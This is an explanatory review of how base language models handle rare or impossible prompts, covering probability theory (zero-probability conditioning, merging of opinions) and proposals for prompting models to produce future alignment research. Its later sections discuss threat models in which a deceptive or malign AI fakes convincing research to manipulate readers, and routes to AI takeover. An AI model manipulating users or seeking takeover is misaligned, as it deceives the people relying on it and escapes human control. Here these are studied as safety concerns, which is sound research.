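More training reduces repetition, much as greater size does. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, then shifted towards correct answers and hallucinations with more training. Instruction training usually pushed models further in the same direction. One exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which more often stopped early or changed the subject.

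The effect of size on learning new tasks is less consistent. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, and scored 81% and 85% on prompts with examples, with overlapping margins of error. An LSTM differed more clearly, scoring 96% despite a slightly higher loss. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that larger networks were generally better at choosing between familiar kinds of function, though size made no difference for some pairs.

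But Raventós and colleagues found that networks with more or wider layers needed more training tasks before they adopted the general rule. This may be because larger networks can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the number of tasks needed. Goddard and colleagues, by contrast, found the same 120° threshold with two, three and ten layers. They kept the number of tasks fixed at 2,048 and varied only their range, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

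These thresholds don't translate directly into recommendations for pretraining text, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a web corpus or define the angle between a planning application and a recipe. More varied text seems likely to help, but the experiments don't show how much variety a base model needs before it applies a general rule to an unfamiliar prompt.

More examples in the prompt help if the task is familiar or the model has learned a general rule. On familiar tasks with only a few examples, Goddard and colleagues' narrowly trained networks beat ordinary least squares, a general method similar to ridge regression, because training had strongly biased them toward such tasks. The same bias caused errors on unfamiliar tasks. Adding examples can also make results worse at first. Xie and colleagues sometimes got better results with no examples than with a few, apparently because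 the unusual format interfered with the model's predictions. In their tests, changing the order of the same four examples altered accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

A model could switch suddenly from one fallback to another. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model might predict from only the most probable explanation of a prompt instead of averaging over several. One more example could then change which explanation it uses.

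Models tend to return to copying in long outputs. Ivgi and colleagues found that as a list gets longer, even the best models move from correct answers to hallucinations, then to rephrasing earlier items, and finally to repeating them word for word. Sampling tokens at random reduces the repetition but produces more hallucinations, so output without repetition may instead contain more convincing mistakes.

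## Conditioning on events of near-zero probability

The usual formula for conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)}$$

Here $A\cap B$ means that $A$ and $B$ both happen. If $P(B)=0$, the formula divides zero by zero, as it did for weather reports beginning with "rain". *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that such conditional probabilities can still exist. People had the concept of conditional probability before they had the formula, so the formula can fail to capture it. Suppose someone throws an infinitely fine dart at a line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured. Given that the dart landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is surely 1/2, even though each point had probability zero.

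Nearly all the points on the dart's line must have probability zero, because at most 10 points can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 1,000 can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. But every finite string of tokens can have a positive probability, because someone could list the strings in order of length and assign one to each. A text therefore has probability zero only because of something about the source, such as a strict grammar. Learning can also produce zeros. In one of Hájek's examples, someone learns that a die landed on an odd number and then gives the even numbers probability zero. Deleting every document that contains a certain phrase has a similar effect on a corpus.

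### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

One way to condition on an event of probability zero is to replace it with a slightly larger event of positive probability, apply the formula, and then shrink the larger event toward the original. For the dart, intervals of equal width around 1/4 and 3/4 give the expected 1/2. But the answer can depend on how the larger event shrinks, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

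Easwaran works through the standard example in *Conditional Probabilities*, using a random point on the surface of a globe. Suppose the point lies on a particular circle through both poles. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of a pole? The parts of the circle that close to a pole make up a third of its length.

| Region that shrinks to the circle | Where the region is widest | Probability of being near a pole |
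|---|---|---|
| The gap between neighbouring lines of longitude | At the equator | $(2-\sqrt3)/2$, or about 13% |
| The same, after moving the poles of the map to where the circle crosses the old equator | At the old poles | 50% |
| A band of constant width along the circle | Equally wide everywhere | 33% |

All three regions shrink to the same circle, but they contain different proportions of land near the old poles at every stage, so the answers don't converge to the same value. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) gives an example with two numbers. A difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 are the same event (unless both numbers are zero), but conditioning on them gives different probabilities. If both numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the probability that they are more than 1 away from zero approaches about 16% as the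 difference approaches 0, but 37% as the ratio approaches 1.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose the office that produces the two-word weather reports very occasionally makes a mistake. If the mistake is printing the words in the wrong order, a report that begins with "rain" continues with "heavy" half the time and "light" half the time. If the mistake is taking both words from the list meant for the second word, the report continues with "rain" 80% of the time and "snow" 20%. These percentages are the same whether the office makes the mistake once in a hundred reports or once in a trillion. The two models that fitted the reports perfectly but disagreed after "rain" make these same two predictions.

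According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is inadmissible. His method conditions on an event as one of a set of alternatives, such as all the circles through the poles, and the answer can change if the same circle belongs to a different set. Borel wanted the measurement described realistically enough to show which events of positive probability the idealised zero-probability events stood for.

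Easwaran defends Kolmogorov's approach because people always learn one thing out of several they might have learned. In his example, two of three prisoners will be executed. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3's chance of survival is still 1/3. The guard could have named prisoner 2 instead, and would have chosen at random if both were to die, so the probability that prisoner 3 survives and the guard names prisoner 1 is 1/6. The probability that the guard names prisoner 1 is 1/2, and the ratio is 1/3. If prisoner 3 conditioned only on "prisoner 1 will be executed", he would get 1/2, because he would be ignoring what else the guard might have said.

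However, Kolmogorov's method doesn't determine what follows "rain". Easwaran explains that we can change the conditional probabilities on a collection of alternatives with total probability zero and still satisfy Kolmogorov's conditions. For the globe, a smooth probability density gives one answer because each line of longitude has neighbours just like it, but the possible first words of a report have no such neighbours. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) points out that an arbitrary event of probability zero has no natural sequence of larger events shrinking to it. A trained network treats some prompts as close to others, but the source doesn't determine which ones.

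### Popper functions and ranked hypotheses

Another option is to start with conditional probabilities instead of deriving them. Karl Popper wrote axioms for a function that gives a value of $P(A\mid B)$ for every pair of statements, and defined ordinary probabilities in terms of it. The ratio formula becomes a multiplication rule:

$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid B\wedge C)\,P(B\mid C)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". If $P(B\mid C)=0$, both sides are zero whatever the value of $P(A\mid B\wedge C)$, so a function of this kind can include the answer 1/2 for the dart. Hájek also thinks conditional probability should be the basic notion. On his view, the ratio is only a constraint that applies when the probabilities in it are well defined and the denominator isn't zero.

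Easwaran prefers Kolmogorov's approach because functions like Popper's can behave strangely when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, two lotteries might each draw a whole number, with every number equally likely. Whatever the first lottery draws, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the second number is almost certain to be larger. By the same reasoning, whatever the second lottery draws, the first number is almost certain to be larger. Someone about to see only the first number would therefore know in advance that they will become almost certain the second is larger. This objection matters less for texts of limited length, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many such texts.

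When applied to texts, Popper's axioms permit too many values for probabilities conditional on zero-probability events. In Easwaran's example, $A$ has probability 1/2, $B$ has probability zero, and $P(A\mid B)$ can take any value from 0 to 1. He also describes a 1955 result by John Kemeny, who showed that in a finite language, satisfying Popper's axioms amounts to having an ordered list of probability distributions. The first distribution gives all the ordinary probabilities and doesn't constrain the values of the later ones.

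Economists know such lists as lexicographic probability systems. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, explains them as a main hypothesis with ranked backups. Someone who observes an event $U$ that has probability zero under the main hypothesis discards that hypothesis and uses the next one:

$$P(A\mid U)=\mu_k(A\mid U),\qquad k=\min\{j:\mu_j(U)>0\}$$

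where $\mu_0$ is the main hypothesis and $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ are the backups in order. Such systems are useful in game theory, because a player may need a plan for what to do if her opponent makes a move she was certain he would never make.

For the weather reports, $\mu_0$ is the ordinary source and $\mu_1$ could be either kind of slip. Reports can confirm $\mu_0$ to any precision without giving any information about which backup to use. The transformers trained on $a^nb^n$ offer only a loose analogy. After an impossible prompt such as "abaa", they sometimes acted as if they had a backup rule, "equal numbers of a's and b's in any order", but they did so for less than half of the prompts, and nobody found a ranked list inside them.

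Instead of ranking the hypotheses strictly, a forecaster could give the backup a weight of one in a million and the main hypothesis the rest. The backup would hardly affect predictions on ordinary reports, but it would determine them completely after "rain", because the main hypothesis would then contribute nothing.

### What forecasters come to agree on

One might hope that enough data would make the forecasters' starting opinions unimportant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two forecasters' probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and suppose that $Q$ rules out everything that $P$ rules out. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the result, with $Q$-probability 1,

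$$\sup_D\,\big|P(D\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)-Q(D\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\big|\;\to\;0$$

where $D$ ranges over all events in the future. If the forecasters rule out exactly the same events, each can be certain that their forecasts will converge.

For example, suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair. Another thinks there is a 99% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time and a 1% chance that it is fair. If the coin is fair, 1,000 tosses will typically favour fairness by hundreds of millions to one, so the two forecasters will then make nearly identical predictions. If the second forecaster had been certain of the 60% figure, no number of tosses would have changed her mind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition about ruled-out events is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

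Suppose both forecasters give zero probability to the coin landing on its edge. One thinks the game would then end, while the other thinks the players would toss again. They can agree on every toss that happens and still disagree about what would follow an edge landing, because the theorem covers only the sequence that occurs. Even for that sequence, the theorem's conclusion holds only with probability 1 under one of the forecasters' own beliefs. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) interprets the theorem as describing what a forecaster believes will happen, and the coin may not behave as either forecaster expects.

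A base model's prompt need not be the next thing the source produces. If the prompt is impossible under the source, it is like the coin landing on its edge. If it is possible but rare, the forecasters will eventually agree about it too, but this could take an enormous amount of data. Two forecasters who differ by at most one in a million on every event in the next document can still completely disagree about what follows an opening with a probability of one in a billion. (The bound $\varepsilon/P(x)$ on a model's error after a single prompt is loose for the same reason.)

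Solomonoff's theory of prediction has similar limits. Its mixture gives every computable source some positive weight $w_i$, so it doesn't rule out anything such a source could produce. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives the mixture's convergence from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 under the true source.

The weights can still matter on other sequences. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which they never come to agree. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) notes that if the source is not computable, there is no general guarantee even on the data the source produces.

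Sterkenburg also proves that on every sequence, however unlikely, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any source in it by at most $-\log w_i$. For a source with weight $w_i = 2^{-40}$, this is 40 bits, no matter how long the sequence is. But a predictor could incur nearly all 40 bits on a single prompt by giving the correct continuation a probability of about one in a trillion.

Every predictor that can run on a computer fails on some simple sequences. A short program can generate one by running the predictor and repeatedly adding whichever next bit, 0 or 1, has a predicted probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's forecasts never converge on this sequence. Sterkenburg traces this argument to Hilary Putnam.

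### A report of a sensational discovery

For prompts that are rare but possible, the ratio formula works without any of these difficulties. The answer may still surprise the user. Suppose a prompt is the opening of a news report that a trawler off Portugal has landed a live trilobite, a sea creature that died out about 250 million years ago. Of all the texts the source produces, let one in 100,000 be a piece of fiction that opens this way, one in a million a hoax, and one in a billion a true report. The probability that a text with this opening is true is then

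$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-9}+10^{-5}+10^{-6}}\approx 0.00009$$

or less than 0.01%. A perfect model would continue the prompt as fiction about 91% of the time. A user who sampled 10,000 continuations could expect about one to come from the hypothesis that the report was true.

The user might try to rule out fiction by adding details, such as a news agency's reference number, the name of a real marine laboratory and its press office's phone number. Suppose these details make fiction 100,000 times less likely but a hoax only 10 times less likely, because hoaxers want their work to look real. Suppose also that every true report would include them, which is the best case for the user.

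| Kind of text | Weight with the opening alone | Share | Weight with the added details | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | $10^{-9}$ | 0.009% | $10^{-9}$ | 1.0% |
| Fiction | $10^{-5}$ | 90.9% | $10^{-10}$ | 0.1% |
| Hoax | $10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | $10^{-7}$ | 98.9% |

The details have made a true report over 100 times more probable than before, but the text is now almost certainly a hoax. To make a true report as likely as a hoax, the user would need to add further details that are 100 times more common in true reports than in hoaxes. Such details are hard to find because competent hoaxers copy whatever true reports usually contain. Hoaxers can't copy some details, such as a correct prediction of the next day's share prices, but the user probably can't supply those either.

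The weights are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If true reports had a starting weight of one in a million instead of one in a billion, the same details would have made the text about 91% likely to be true. For ordinary news, such as a council closing a swimming pool, true reports would greatly outnumber hoaxes and fiction from the start.

### Accurate predictions that the user didn't want

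One of two separate problems that can arise with the trilobite prompt is that the correct conditional probabilities may not be what the user wanted, as with the planning application for Neptune. The user wants to know what a report would say if a trawler really had landed a trilobite, but a perfect model would almost always continue the detailed prompt as a hoax. More data and lower loss can't help, because the model's prediction is already correct.

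The other problem is that a trained model may not come close to the correct probabilities. Suppose a model reverses the shares of hoaxes and true reports after the detailed prompt, giving true reports 98.9% and hoaxes 1.0%. The source produces the prompt only about once in 10 million texts, so the mistake hardly affects the loss and training does almost nothing directly to correct it. A trained model might still get the proportions roughly right without ever having seen this prompt, if it has learned from many other texts how hoaxes differ from true reports and how common each is. Separately trained Pythia models agreed least on rare tokens, which is weak evidence that such generalization is unreliable.

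The two problems can work in opposite directions. The model with the reversed shares would usually give the user the intended report, but only because it predicts badly, so improving its predictions would make it less useful for this purpose. A user who receives a sober account of the trawler's catch can't easily tell whether the model treated the report as true or was writing a convincing hoax, because a good hoax and a true report can be word for word the same for several paragraphs.

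If the user could condition on the report being true as well as on its text, the ratio formula would still give an answer, because true reports have a weight of $10^{-9}$. But if no true report of a live trilobite could have appeared, that weight is zero and, as before, the formula gives no answer. Trilobites might have survived unnoticed in deep water, or a laboratory might have bred something like them and lost a few at sea. A report of the first case would quote marine biologists, while a report of the second would probably quote the laboratory's lawyers. The source assigns zero probability to both cases, so the user would have to choose which to ask about.

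## Asking for text from a situation nobody has written in

To get a base model to write something better than people have written so far, a user has to describe a situation in which someone would have written it. One proposal is to start the prompt with the heading of a future document, such as a 2050 post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. If the model predicts well enough, the post should contain something like the research people will have done by then, and researchers could read it now. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a more ambitious version where the model imitates a researcher with superhuman ability.

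A predictor is appealing partly because it favours likely continuations over ones that best achieve some goal. In an example from the same post, a request for a lot of paperclips produces a story about someone buying them in a shop, not a plan to turn everything into paperclips. But the most likely source of a text headed "2050" may not be the one the user has in mind.

| How the text could have come about | What would probably follow the heading |
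|---|---|
| A researcher wrote it in 2050 | The research the user wants |
| Someone today made up the date | Fiction, a joke or a piece of forecasting |
| Someone typed it as a prompt for a language model | More instructions, or a typical model's answer |
| An AI wrote it to influence whoever reads it | Something that looks like good research and may not be |

### Predicting what the corpus would contain

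In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is the same as if the diamond were still there. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that produces its corpus. People write things because of what happens in the world, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into tokens.

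Hubinger and colleagues call a prompt an observation conditional, because it specifies only that a text came through this process. An ideal predictor would infer which states of the world most likely produced the text, and then use them to predict what comes next. Its inference depends on what else it has learned. For example, a model that has learned little about Hubinger might infer that his reason for leaving the San Francisco Bay Area was to be near his family. If it had learned that he grew up there, it might have to give more weight to an earthquake as the reason.

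A model has to infer when a document was written, and a post dated 2050 allows two readings. The post could be real, if developers go on collecting training text until 2050. Or, if the corpus ends where it does now, someone in the present could have written the post under a false date. Ordinary training text fits both readings. It covers many years, so text from later years would be plausible, and developers do sometimes train a model further on newer text. But a model that has learned a strict cut-off date would have to treat any later date as false. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023, based partly on informal tests with GPT-3.5, was that the models of the time mostly predicted text from an alternative present.

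They don't say which reading would be better for the user. A model that predicts only the present can't easily return work that nobody in the present could do. If the prompt states that the work exists anyway, the prediction has to account for it somehow. A fairly tame explanation could be that research in this alternative present is generally further along. Advanced research is less surprising in a real 2050, but by then powerful AI systems may be doing much of the writing.

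### From fiction to manipulation

The most obvious unwanted explanation is that the text is fiction. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a good title for a serious book, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would also suit an April Fools' Day post. They suggest adding observations that a joke would be unlikely to produce, such as the same page seen on several days, technical reviews elsewhere, news coverage, and endorsements with cryptographic signatures. They expect this to work well enough in the long run.

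The trilobite report is a reason for doubt, since the details added there mostly replaced fiction with a hoax. Sufficiently unlikely details can also make the text look like a prompt, and the model might then predict how a person would lengthen the prompt, which isn't useful. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve this problem anyway to sell their models, and that the solution will depend largely on inductive bias. The model should predict what would follow if the text really appeared in the corpus, even when the text is obviously a prompt.

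They worry much more about the model predicting another AI. Someone who found an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 would have assumed that people played it, whereas by 2022 the player was almost certainly a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve, very good research becomes stronger evidence that an AI wrote it, and some of those systems could be malign. If a full solution to the alignment problem appears within a year, people may have found it, or a deceptive AI may have published something that looks like a solution, knowing that people with language models would ask for exactly this text.

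Predicting what a malign superintelligence would write can be dangerous even if the predictor is neither superintelligent nor malign. A person trying their best to write what one would write is also a bad source of advice. The danger exists even if the corpus contains no text by such an AI, because a good predictor would still give some probability to one existing that it hasn't seen.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, unlike a hoaxer, could fake any observation a user might ask for. If so, adding details can't push the probability of manipulation below the model's starting probability that such an AI already exists. Any observation less likely than that is more likely to come from the AI than from people. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* has a comparable example from a novel about time travel, in which someone arranges things so that the only consistent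 message from their future self should be the password to a computer system. Instead they receive "Do not mess with time", which is also consistent and is easier to bring about.

James Lucassen turns the assumption into a formula in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Let $n$ be the probability that the predicted world contains no manipulative AI, before any condition is applied, and let $c$ be the probability that the condition would come about without one. A manipulative AI would meet the condition with probability 1, so

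$$P(\text{no manipulation}\mid\text{condition}) = \frac{nc}{nc+1-n}$$

If $n=0.99$, the probability that people wrote the text is 91% when the condition has a one-in-ten chance and 9% when it has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Lucassen then compares this with carrying out the same plan in reality, which succeeds with probability $c$. The formula gives a value above $c$ whenever $n > 1/(2-c)$, so for a plan that is very unlikely to work, $n$ only has to be a little above one half. On these assumptions, even the 9% case has a better chance than a one-in-a-thousand plan. But the comparison counts every text without manipulation as a success and ignores fallback plans. People who thought they had a fair chance without the model would give up that chance if they trusted a text that is 91% likely to be manipulation.

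The formula also describes an ideal forecaster, which a trained network may not resemble. When Yadlowsky and colleagues gave a transformer examples that fit no familiar function, its predictions became erratic. A base model prompted for a complete solution might similarly write something vague or incoherent without representing a hidden superintelligence. That would be safer, but the user wouldn't get the research they asked for.

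### Generalising far, but not too far

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers someone prompting a GPT model for one of his posts from 2050. The aim is to get ideas he hasn't had yet, so the model has to generalise well beyond his existing writing. But if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work) is going to take over before 2050, a model that generalises too well will predict this and return what a superhuman AI would write under Wentworth's name. Nobody knows how wide the range is between too little generalisation and too much, or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

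A nearer date is safer because it leaves less time for a takeover. Lucassen makes the same point about asking for 10 years of simulated history instead of 1,000. But a large advance is also less likely by a nearer date, which raises the suspicion that something other than people produced it.

Wentworth contrasts prediction with an ideal version of the idea, in which the researchers are uploaded minds who work for a long time in a stable, simulated environment. No AI takes over there because the people who run the simulation don't include one. He argues that prompting can't do this because a prompt conditions the prediction on evidence, while the simulation requires a counterfactual. Learning that a school closed on a January morning is evidence that it snowed, but imagining that the head teacher closed it on a whim doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a prompt that describes a peaceful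 2050 makes a predictor infer what would have led to such a text, while a counterfactual would simply remove the takeover. Wentworth mentions work that got decent answers to counterfactual questions by changing a GPT model's internals, but he doubts that these methods can yet handle something as complicated as a world without an AI takeover.

He measures in bits how much help people need. If the model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, then survival requires $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of improvement over the expected course of events. At 20 bits, the chance is about one in a million. Explanations normally too far-fetched to consider then start to matter, because the ordinary route to survival is just as improbable. For example, there might have been a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, or aliens might have stopped the AI. Hardly any of these worlds contain researchers working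 quietly for decades, and in some of them nobody is left to write posts. Even a successful counterfactual on "AI doesn't take over" would therefore be too vague at 20 bits, and the user would have to specify in some detail how takeover was avoided.

Wentworth concludes that imitating researchers can supply only a limited number of bits, so it helps mainly if people are already close to solving the problem. Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prompting without safeguards. Its safety depends on how likely malign AI was to appear anyway, so it adds little unless someone finds conditions that change the odds. Wentworth still thinks prompting for research is the best of the simple ideas. If very capable models arrived next month and nobody could delay their release, he would prompt for research from the near future and read the results before asking for research from further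 ahead.

One reader objected that a one-in-a-million chance of survival is far too pessimistic. Wentworth answered that the model's estimate matters rather than ours. A model able to generalise that far would probably also predict confidently whether a takeover was coming. This is plausible for an ideal predictor but less so for a trained network, which might extrapolate a person's style and interests well but world events badly.

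### Can a prompt reach another kind of world?

Wentworth's strongest claim is that if our world is not safe from AI takeover, no prompt will make a GPT model write what someone in a safe world would write. All of the training text comes from our world, so a model cannot learn from it how writing differs between the two. Whatever prompt the user enters, the text that follows it in our world was written by someone in our world. He allows one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but writing that program would require already knowing how to simulate the researchers without the model.

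Other readers pointed out that fiction, outdated histories and mistakes describe worlds that differ from ours. Wentworth replied that authors in our world wrote those too. A novelist can make up a post from a safer 2050, but doesn't know what a researcher there would have discovered, which is what the prompt is meant to elicit. He accepts that forum posts vary by date, so a model could learn how they change over the years and extend the trend. He objects to the "safe from takeover" part, which doesn't vary across the posts.

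He and one of these readers agreed that they differed on whether enough prompting could get a model to treat the request as factual writing from a different setting. The reader thought it could, and Wentworth didn't. Wentworth is right about a perfect predictor of the corpus that assigns all its probability to the kind of world it is in. If the predictor assigns some probability to worlds where a takeover is coming and some to worlds where it isn't, evidence in a prompt can shift probability between them. Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning this way, as choosing among possibilities to which the model already assigns some probability.

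The claim is even weaker for a trained model, because it can reach low loss with almost any predictions after such a prompt. A model could have learned from ordinary text how researchers write when they have time, money and quiet, and could combine this with what it has learned about alignment research. But it might fail to combine them, as networks often did when tested on new combinations for which a grammar determined the right answer.

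Another reply is that a world can be unlikely without being strange. If a prompt lists the weather for 30 days, each with an even chance of rain, any particular list has a probability of about one in a billion, yet none needs a special explanation. A user could in principle choose weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favour very strict AI regulation win. That would make a malign AI less likely through ordinary events. Hubinger and colleagues consider more drastic events for the same purpose, such as a solar flare or a disaster that destroys chip factories.

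The reader who suggested the weather also saw that an unlikely pattern can look arranged. Ten tossed coins all land heads with a probability of 1 in 1,024, but people who see ten coins lying heads up on a table will assume that someone arranged them. Weather that happens to get the right politicians elected also looks arranged. Whether it is evidence of an AI depends on whether the AI would have produced that exact pattern. If the user picks the 30 days by tossing coins, an AI in the predicted world can't anticipate the list, so weather that matches it is no more probable with the AI than without it. Lucassen's formula doesn't apply in that case because it assumes that the AI meets the condition with probability 1. An AI could more easily anticipate conditions chosen because they help the user.

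James Lucassen recommends using the broadest condition that would be enough, since every extra detail makes the condition less probable. When Adam Jermyn summarised this as using the least specific condition that achieves the goal, Lucassen mostly agreed, but wanted a more rigorous proof before ruling out exceptions. This advice is in tension with the earlier advice to add details to make fiction less likely. The best details to add would be ones that jokes lack and real research has anyway, since these would make the condition only slightly less probable.

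A user could also avoid distant dates. One suggestion is to have the model repeatedly predict a single day of a real researcher's work. Each time, the researcher wakes on the same date with written notes from all the previous rounds but no memory of them. The date moves forward only as fast as real time does, and the model can occasionally query the actual researcher about what they would do, to check its predictions. The remaining danger is an AI takeover within that short period, which is less likely than one by 2050.

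Hubinger and colleagues are doubtful about feeding a model's output back to it in this way. A year of research is unlikely to appear overnight, and each further round makes the notes harder to explain. The model may well conclude, correctly, that a predictive model wrote them, which would give it no reason to go on predicting a human. They prefer many separate runs on different parts of a problem. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, about one run in a hundred will do so. The check with the real researcher is the better safeguard against gradual drift, though a person can only compare the model's answers with work they can do themselves.

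### Dates, sources and the order of training

Several fixes change the training instead of the prompt. In one, developers would insert each document's date and web address at random points in its text, marked off by special tags. Users could then ask for a text with the Alignment Forum's address and a 2050 date, which would rule out a parody on another website. They could also have the model guess the date and address of a text it has just read.

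Labels are only observations, and they can be wrong. Suppose one document in a million has a misprinted year. A perfect predictor would continue a 2050 label with an ordinary post from the present, because that label only appears in the corpus through a misprint. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training. This rules out misprints, but it also makes a 2050 label impossible in any corpus collected before 2050, so the continuation depends on the model's inductive bias. The model could easily extend a trend it learned from thousands of real dates, or write as if it were still the most recent year in its training data.

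Training in chronological order deals with this more directly. Developers show the model text from January, then February and so on, so that it always predicts text later than anything it has learned from. A request for next month's posts then closely resembles what the model did throughout training, but a request for text from the distant future doesn't. A corpus that runs from 2000 to 2026 contains over 300 one-month steps but has room for only one separate jump of 24 years, the distance from 2026 to 2050. Short gaps between batches therefore give the model no examples of long-range prediction, and long gaps give it very few examples of predicting across a gap at all. A model that reliably predicts a month ahead might reach further by repeating the step, though errors would build up as they do in long calculations.

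Developers could also filter the corpus to remove text that makes a condition implausible. This builds the condition into the training data, so the model has less reason to look for a strange explanation. But the model may instead learn to predict the filter. Lucassen adds that removing text that suggests manipulative AI is likely would also make the model less capable, and so less able to do the research.

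Removing all AI-written text from the training data is meant to teach the model that such text is never collected, even though AI exists in the world. A few AI-written documents that slip past the filter would contradict that rule. Even with a perfect filter, the training data would fit several other rules equally well, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

Training a model only on text from before powerful AI lowers the probability it initially assigns to such an AI already being active, but leaves a smaller and older corpus. Developers could instead keep the newer text and prompt the model with an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But a model trained on text up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that no such war happened, so it might treat a report of one as fiction.

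### Dating the text back

In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Abram Demski proposes a way to check whether a labelled model does what its labels suggest. His example is asking for news from 2030. A chatbot might extrapolate from real news, borrow from science fiction or write whatever pleases users, and the person asking can't tell which. Demski would skip chatbot training and teach the model to answer separate queries about a text, such as when it was published or what kind of document it is. Swapping the input and output of each training example teaches the model the reverse task, such as writing a text to match a given date.

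The two abilities may not fit together. Demski's brother gave the Claude chatbot samples of his emails so that it could learn his style. Claude summarised the style as clear, concise and professional, then used the summary to write emails that sounded nothing like him. For dates, the test is whether the model assigns its own "2030" news to 2030 when it sees the text without the label. In terms of probabilities, for a text $t$ and a date $d$, a consistent model satisfies

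$$P(t\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid t)\,P(t)}{P(d)}$$

The left side is the probability the model assigns to a text given a date. The right side combines the probability it assigns to the date given the text, the probability it assigns to the text without any label, and how common the date is. Training would estimate both sides and add a penalty for the KL divergence between them.

A reader pointed out that some texts don't reveal their date. "Saturday, Last Quarter" correctly describes the day and the moon's phase on 10 January 2026, but nobody could recover the date from it. The equation allows for this. The moon reaches its last quarter on a Saturday a little less than twice a year, so over ten years a consistent model would spread its guess over about 18 dates.

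A request for news from 2030 needs at least two labels, the date and the type of document. The effect of each label on its own doesn't determine their combined effect, so Demski would train the model on many combinations of labels. He also wants the model to learn nothing from which labels are present. If most documents with a named author are academic papers, then naming an author could make any text sound academic. Rewording a query shouldn't change the answer either.

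The check would catch some failures. A 1995 novel about life in 2030 is labeled 1995, so a model that has learned to date texts by publication should date an imitation of it to 1995. If the model wrote such an imitation as news from 2030, the two sides of the equation would not match, and the penalty would push the model away from it. But the check can't be used to choose between two versions of 2030 that both look new, because no real article from 2030 exists to correct either the writing or the dating. One model might predict a banking crisis and another a boom, and each could date its own articles to 2030 with complete consistency.

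Demski expects labels and consistency to make real extrapolation more likely, but he admits that the model has no examples from 2030 and could still be drawing on science fiction in ways nobody can detect.

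## Tests with prompts about what came after the training text

Nobody can yet check a model's version of an Alignment Forum post from 2050, but researchers have tried two easier tests. They have asked models whether articles with late dates are genuine. They have also trained models only on old text and then prompted them about later events.

### Articles with altered dates

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes an informal test of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 era. Hubinger and colleagues gave it excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same article dated after 2022, even when nothing else in the text indicated the year.

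The model's judgements were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, although a model that had learned a firm end date for its training text should reject both. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and a report of Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms. Hubinger and colleagues are only weakly confident that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

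They also found that GPT-3.5, when told to write from a later date, tended to use "today" to mean the real present. An early draft of their paper included an example in which adding a future date seemed to improve the model's writing about AI safety, but they removed it after further tests made them doubt the effect.

Naming an organisation made a clearer difference. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a later model, text-davinci-003, wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading began with "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. It could have produced this introduction just by imitating confident reports. Both models had also received some training to follow instructions, so their answers are only indirect evidence about base models.

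### Surprise at later events

A model trained only on old text allows a better test, because researchers know what happened next. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that telling a modern model to pretend not to know later events is not enough, because no prompt can fully remove its hindsight. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that the problem is worst when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a user who asks for a 1928 view of American shares doesn't mention the crash of 1929, but a modern model's answer may still sound wary.

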